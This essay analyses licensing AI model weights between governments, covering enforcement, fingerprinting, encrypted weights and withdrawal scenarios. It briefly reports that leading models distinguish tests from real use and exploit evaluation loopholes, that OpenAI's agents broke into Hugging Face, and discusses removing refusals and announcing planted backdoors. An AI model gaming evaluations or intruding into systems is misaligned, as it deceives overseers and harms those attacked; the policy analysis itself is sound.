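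Distillation does not usually reproduce the whole model, and the recipient needs a reasonably capable model to start from. But these obstacles are likely to shrink. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, describes how the cost of reproducing an ability falls once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Even if a supplier kept its weights secret throughout a ten-year agreement, the recipient could train its own model to do much of the same work well before the agreement ended.

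## How a clause licensing weights would work in practice

No state seems to have published an agreement that licenses a model's weights to another state, so this section draws the terms of such a clause from related documents. Meta's Llama licence restricts what users may do with the model. American 123 agreements forbid retransfer without consent and provide for inspection and return. Belfield also proposes monitoring licensees for copying and dangerous fine-tuning. The table lists six terms based on these sources and shows how each would work if the recipient held ordinary, readable weights on its own computers.

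| Term | Can the supplier detect a breach? | Can it reverse one? | What the nuclear counterpart achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses only | Rarely, unless someone talks or publishes | No | Diverted material leaves a gap in the accounts |
| No onward transfer | Only if the copy surfaces | No | Recipients ask for consent, because shipments are hard to hide |
| No altering of safeguards | Sometimes, by testing the versions in use | Yes, if the recipient cooperates | A state needs a visible plant to enrich or reprocess |
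| Inspection | Yes, a refusal is obvious | Only by persuading the recipient | Inspectors can check all declared material |
| Suspension | Perhaps for a national service, hardly for a small team | No | A reactor runs short of fuel unless others supply it |
| Return or destruction | No | No | Every kilogram returned leaves the state with less |

### Use, copying and alteration

A supplier would struggle to enforce a civilian-use term because using a model does not change its weights. If a state diverts uranium from a power station to a weapon, the station's accounts show a shortfall. A recipient could use a licensed model to summarise hospital records in the morning and choose settings for jamming radar in the afternoon, and the file would stay the same. The recipient also keeps the logs and decides what goes into them.

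Tse and colleagues list some indirect ways for a developer to learn about misuse of weights it no longer controls. It can look for patterns of abuse on similar models that it hosts, monitor modified versions that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. These methods can reveal a new kind of misuse, such as a type of phishing campaign, but would seldom show that a particular defence ministry was responsible. A company that hosts a model can also put hidden marks in its output to show where a text or image came from, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without the marks or train them away.

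Permitted use is hard to define as well as to observe. India and the United States disagreed in 1974 about whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, and that was a fairly narrow question. A model could give the same answer whether the recipient was looking for a flaw in its own utility's pump software, which is ordinary maintenance, or in a neighbour's, which is preparation for an attack.

A ban on sharing the model further is somewhat easier to enforce, because the supplier can make each recipient's copy slightly different. Tse and colleagues describe such fingerprints, which let someone trace a modified model back to its source. Five yes-or-no marks are enough to tell 20 recipients apart (2⁵ = 32), so the supplier could repeat the pattern in many parts of the file. If a copy appeared on a message board, as LLaMA did, the supplier would have a good chance of learning which recipient's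 copy it was. Knowing this, officials might be more careful with the file.

According to Tse and colleagues, fingerprints are harder to preserve in weights that other people can modify than in a hosted model. Two recipients could also find some of the marks by comparing their files. Identifying a leaked copy would not bring it back, and a copy that one state secretly gave an ally might never be discovered. By contrast, Japan could hardly have hidden its 1978 shipment of spent fuel to Britain, for which it asked American consent, if it had not asked.

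A ban on altering safeguards is hard to verify if the recipient is allowed to adapt the model. Any fine-tuning changes the file, so comparing hashes cannot distinguish a permitted medical version from one with its safeguards removed. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety evaluation covers only the version tested, and that nobody has to evaluate modified versions before people use them. A licence could require the recipient to have each version evaluated before deploying it. Inspectors could then send test requests to the versions they knew about, but a state that wanted to deceive them could show them an intact copy and keep a stripped one elsewhere.

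Altered safeguards are still the easiest breach to repair. A health ministry that accidentally weakened a model's refusals can reload the original file and fine-tune it again with more care. Flaws discovered after delivery are similarly easy to repair because the supplier can send a corrected version, although, as Tse and colleagues point out, corrections to downloaded weights help only those who choose to install them. With a cooperative recipient, this term would probably do more good than any of the others.

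### Inspection, suspension and return

Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site, check that the servers ran the declared software, read the logs and interview engineers. They would have a reasonable chance of finding an undeclared service that ran on 500 chips, but little chance of finding 16 chips in a defence ministry or a drive holding the weights in a safe. A clean inspection would therefore be good evidence of compliance on the declared machines but very weak evidence of compliance elsewhere.

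The IAEA faces a similar limit in states without an Additional Protocol, where it can draw conclusions only about declared material. But undeclared uranium has to come from a mine, an enrichment plant or another state, and obtaining it from any of these may leave traces. An undeclared copy of a model can be made from the declared one in minutes.

Recipients would also object to foreigners reading the questions their officials ask the model. A possible answer comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, which suggests that an AI system could examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to its declared limits. The paper calls the idea speculative and intends it for finding projects that are building dangerous new models. It could also work for a weight licence if both sides trusted the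 inspecting system and the recipient gave it complete logs.

Suspension would be a weak penalty because the recipient's copy would keep working even if the supplier stopped sending updates and newer models. A reactor, by contrast, needs fresh fuel every year or two, so an embargo eventually hurts unless another country supplies the fuel, as France did at Tarapur.

Return or destruction adds almost nothing, because even a successful erasure test on every declared machine would not rule out another copy.

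All six terms might still be worth writing down. Many officials follow rules because their government has agreed to them, and an engineer who objects to a secret military project is more likely to report it if it clearly breaks a treaty. A documented breach also gives the supplier grounds for sanctions. But the terms depend mainly on the recipient's own institutions, so they are less useful with the recipients that particularly worry the supplier.

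### A recipient leaves in year three

A state might join an agreement, halt its large training runs and get a leading model for its hospitals, tax office and water utilities. In year three, a new government might withdraw, send the inspectors home and restart the training programme. The supplier's options would then depend on how it had provided the model.

If the state used the model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can close its accounts the same day. It can also be selective, for instance by cutting off the defence ministry at once and giving the hospitals three months to find a replacement. The state keeps the answers it has received. If 5,000 officials each received ten tokens a second during eight-hour days, two years of 250 working days each would produce:

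*50,000 tokens × 28,800 seconds × 500 days = 720 billion tokens*

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Real offices would generate far less than 720 billion, because officials don't question a model all day without pause, but even a tenth of that would be plenty of text to train a replacement. The replacement might then have some of the original model's abilities, even though the supplier had kept its weights.

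If the model runs in a supplier-run data centre on the state's territory, the supplier sends a shutdown command, and machines that lose contact with the supplier stop automatically. The new government can seize the building, but the disks hold only encrypted weights. But the chips may be worth more than the model to a state that is about to resume training. Belfield wants chips that stop working unless their certificate is regularly renewed, though he expects them only in a later phase of chip controls. Until then, the supplier would have to write off the chips and get its staff out in time.

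If the state runs encrypted weights on its own chips, the supplier can end access by not renewing the licence, and under a 30-day licence the model stops within a month. But the two draft treaties would require a departing state to give six or twelve months' notice. If the supplier had promised to renew until the withdrawal took effect, the state could spend those months attacking the chips' security while still running the model on them. The agreement could avoid this by making each renewal depend on a recent inspection, so that expelling the inspectors would end the licence regardless of the notice period. The state would still have the encrypted file, and the supplier would have to assume that specialists were trying to extract the key.

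With plain weights, the supplier can do nothing to the copy itself. It can demand deletion, and the new government may claim to have complied. It can withhold newer models, impose sanctions and stop selling chips. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would keep states outside the system from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. This would hinder the new training programme much more than it would hinder a small team using the old model.

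Hendrycks and colleagues mention a more devious precaution, which is for companies to try to deter thieves by announcing that they have planted backdoors in their weights. A supplier could do this with a licensed model, but no sensible government would run its hospitals on software it knew contained a deliberate weakness.

The supplier's most useful response is probably to protect itself. It still has the same model, so its engineers can remove the refusals and use the model to find flaws in the software that controls the supplier's own water pumps. They would need to repair those flaws before the other state could exploit them. This response would help less against chemical or biological weapons, because defences against those take much longer to build.

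### Conditions to meet before delivery

After it delivers plain weights, a supplier can rely only on the recipient's goodwill and fear of penalties. It therefore has to secure whatever it considers essential, both in the model and in the recipient's promises, before it sends the file. If the recipient state has agreed to dismantle a chip cluster, pass a law or build a secure data centre, it should do so first. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on how the United States could use AI benefits to win international agreements, recommends small, reversible steps when the parties distrust each other. Hosted access can be one of those steps, but a transfer of plain weights can't because it is irreversible.

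#### Approval based on worst-case tests

The supplier should base its approval on worst-case tests, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and not on tests of the model as shipped. Tse and colleagues list other changes testers should try, such as editing the weights directly, shrinking the file and merging the model with others. They also warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring score may understate the risk.

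The standard should be stricter when there are more recipients. In the earlier example of 20 recipients, a leak within five years was very likely even though each recipient was careful. A supplier that plans to license a model to 20 states should therefore approve it only if it would be willing to publish the model. But a model that is safe to publish hardly needs a licence, so a weight licence makes most sense for a model that the supplier would entrust to one or two governments with excellent security but would not publish.

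Toh and Jain propose assigning AI systems to three tiers of access according to their capability, autonomy, the fields they affect, and their purpose and safety record. The criterion that gives the strictest result decides the tier. People could download weights in the lowest tier and sometimes in the middle one, while the most capable systems would be available only to vetted organisations, and their use would be recorded. A declared purpose can move a system to a stricter tier but never to a looser one. Under the same rule, a state could not get a leading model's weights more easily by saying it wanted them for schools.

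#### Filtered training data

A clause can require that dangerous material be filtered out of the training data, which the recipient cannot easily undo. Tse and colleagues write that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. The main limits found so far are that the tests used small models and that the missing documents are easy to supply later, so filtering is a useful precaution but not sufficient.

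A recipient may reasonably complain that a filtered model is less useful for its vaccine researchers, but hosted access could meet their needs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities so that verified virologists can use abilities that are closed to anonymous users, and revoking access if someone misuses it. A state could therefore hold the weights of a filtered model for general work while a few dozen of its scientists used an unfiltered one on the supplier's servers. This would do little about cyberattacks, because filtering is a poor defence against them.

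#### Narrow models

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing narrow models, such as those that only read chest scans or plan deliveries, because they are easier to evaluate and harder to misuse than general ones. But if a supplier fine-tunes a general model to discuss only medicine, most of the general knowledge remains in the weights, and further fine-tuning may bring it out again. Training a small model on medical data alone is safer.

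Some narrow models are dangerous because of their subject. Toh and Jain would put a system specialised in biological design in a stricter tier than a general system of equal capability. A crop-disease model might therefore need closer examination than a much larger model that translates tax forms.

#### Delayed release

*Sharing the AI Windfall* also suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the best. The delay gives defenders time to prepare. Tse and colleagues judge a model partly by how much harm society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to release this year may be acceptable next year, once utilities have repaired their software. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise see limiting the spread of AI as a way to gain time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

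A licensed model is also worth less the longer the supplier waits to transfer it. If the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about a year, a supplier that waited eighteen months would be offering a model worse than those available for free. The delay has to be shorter than that lag but long enough for defenders to act. Six months might be enough for a large technology company, but it is very little time for a small water utility.

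### The case for handing over the weights

The strongest argument for transferring weights is that the supplier may be the one to break the agreement. Suppose that in year three the supplier's new government demands trade concessions and threatens to turn off the model. If the recipient uses hosted access or encrypted weights, the threat could disrupt its hospitals and tax office. If it holds unencrypted weights, the threat has no effect on the services it already runs. An arrangement that lets the supplier stop a dangerous recipient also lets it put pressure on an innocent one, and Fable 5's users have already seen how quickly access can end.

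The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei make this argument in a paper described in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). They identify three problems with relying on a foreign closed model: data leave the country, the state cannot oversee the model, and the owner can stop the service at any time. A domestic closed model solves only the first two, since its owner can also cut users off. According to Cheung and Wang, Beijing wants government agencies, banks and the armed forces to hold the weights so that they can run models offline and test and fine-tune them on classified data.

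Encrypted weights would only partly meet this need. A ministry could use them offline until the licence expired, but it would have to install software approved by a foreign supplier on its classified machines and get the supplier's permission for each kind of fine-tuning. Intelligence agencies in most countries would probably refuse such terms.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, makes a second argument, that no binding agreement on extreme AI risks will attract broad support unless it offers access to the technology. Stauffacher notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He sees the NPT as both a model and a warning. Article IV promised peaceful nuclear technology in return for restrictions, but many countries in the Global South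 believe that the nuclear powers delivered too little of it. He argues that an AI equivalent would need to provide access that was "real, funded, and early".

Plain weights are an unusually credible benefit because a recipient can load them on the day it signs, whereas it has to trust the supplier to honour a promise of ten years of hosted access. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that sharing may reproduce dependence. They cite global health, where countries have supplied genetic material for research and usually received little of the benefit from products such as pandemic vaccines. The permanence of a transfer worries suppliers, but it is a large part of the transfer's value to states with such experiences.

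Stauffacher recommends adapting open models to national languages, farming and health care, rather than asking for licensed copies of leading closed models. He says this provides most of the benefit for development at a fraction of the cost. He would apply the binding rules only to systems trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Many states could therefore get much of what they need from models well below that level.

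He also gives a security reason for running AI domestically. When attacks in June 2026 hit large data centres in the Gulf, outages spread to banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A state that ran a copy on its own computers could avoid some of that exposure, although its data centre could also be attacked.

The argument about defenders has the most corporate support. On 24 July 2026, companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and IBM published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft later reported more than 270 signatories. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that customers who hold the weights control their own data and avoid dependence on one provider. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of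 failure.

The signatories had a recent example in Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that month. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. A supplier could avoid this by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But a utility that had not applied before an attack would have to wait for approval during it.

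The letter's signatories include OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed, and many companies that sell chips or computing power and would gain from wider use of open weights. They also concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The letter discusses public release in the American market, and only part of its case applies to a licence between states. A recipient government would gain control over its data and its defences, but a single ministry with a confidential copy would provide very little of the public scrutiny that the signatories praise, because that depends on many outsiders having the model.

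#### Reducing the risk of a cut-off

Suppliers could keep their best weights and still make recipients less afraid of losing access. They could put money in escrow, which the recipient would collect if the supplier cut off access without cause. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests escrow for broken agreements generally. Suppliers could also share control of renewals. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it. A similar scheme could let any three of five states renew an encrypted model's licence, so that the supplier alone could not end it. But the supplier would then need some of the other states to agree before it could stop a dangerous recipient, which might take weeks.

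The most practical remedy is probably a backup. The recipient would use the newest model through revocable access and also hold the plain weights of an older, weaker model that could keep essential services running. India wanted similar insurance when it asked for a fuel reserve in 2008, though unlike fuel, the backup model would not run out. The supplier would give up little control by providing it, because it would be no more dangerous than what people could already download. During a dispute, patients would get a worse service but would not lose it overnight. A government that wants the best model for classified work would still be dissatisfied.

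### The case against

Hendrycks and colleagues compare publicly releasing dangerous weights to publishing instructions for a biological weapon. Once released, the weights are "irreversibly proliferated", so anyone can use them and no later decision can withdraw them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree never to release the weights of models that match expert virologists, just as the Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons.

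Hendrycks and colleagues' argument concerns public release, so it does not apply directly to a licence between governments. They consider public release potentially much worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than states to use biological weapons. The risk of a transfer to one careful government is closer to that of theft by a superpower. If an employee leaks the file, the risk is closer to that of public release, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention staff who believe that everyone should have the technology. They also think that even leading American companies cannot realistically protect their weights from the most capable states. A recipient's health ministry would be unlikely to do better.

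Small yearly risks add up when a supplier cannot withdraw a leaked model. If the model gave terrorists a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that they could not otherwise cause, the chance of at least one such disaster over 30 years would be about 3 percent (1 − 0.999³⁰). If the supplier could withdraw the model after the first year, the chance would stay near 0.1 percent. These figures are invented, and better vaccines or detection would lower the risk over time.

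Some Chinese scholars, like some Americans, support withholding certain models. Cheung and Wang report that Huang Li wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish because people could use them to make biological or chemical weapons or to find flaws in computer systems. Chen Bing proposes export controls and security reviews for advanced open-source technology, and would in principle keep the technology most important to national security closed. China had not made these academic proposals law by August 2026, but they suggest that the two leading AI powers might agree on which weights should never leave the country that developed them.

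Even the companies' letter and Stauffacher's paper are compatible with such a list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and that poorer regions could lose out without them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to draw the line and who should decide.

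### If similar models are already public

Supporters of a transfer can reply that its marginal risk is low because the recipient, and any terrorist, could download something similar anyway. By early 2025, there was high-level agreement that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

The reply is correct in many cases, but it fails for any model good enough to persuade a state to sign. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and Cheung and Wang count more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from the Qwen family. If a licensed model were no better than these, a leak would change very little, but no state would accept limits in return for it.

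A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.AI) gave Cheung and Wang a similar reply, arguing that publishing China's best models changes little because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's national security with them, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. His company publishes its weights, so he has an interest in this view. He also leaves out attacks by small teams, which need far fewer chips.

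The range of publicly available models may also change. In July 2026, American officials were considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models, and China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced ones. If governments restricted new releases, the models already downloaded would remain, but a newly licensed model would soon be well ahead of them. A leak would then matter more than the supplier had estimated at the time of approval.

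A supplier could learn more from the comparison by measuring benefits and dangers separately. Suppose the best free model scores 60 on medical questions in the recipient's language and 50 on finding flaws in pump software, and the supplier is considering two models for a licence. The first scores 90 on the medical questions and, after testers have removed its refusals, 51 on the pump software. Licensing it would help the recipient's doctors a great deal and attackers hardly at all. The second also scores 90 on the medical questions but 80 on the pump software, so the supplier should offer it only through its own servers.

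A developer is most likely to be able to build a model that has the useful skills without the dangerous ones when a state wants it for language, medical knowledge or tax rules. This would be much harder for a state that mainly wants help with software, where the useful and dangerous skills are largely the same.
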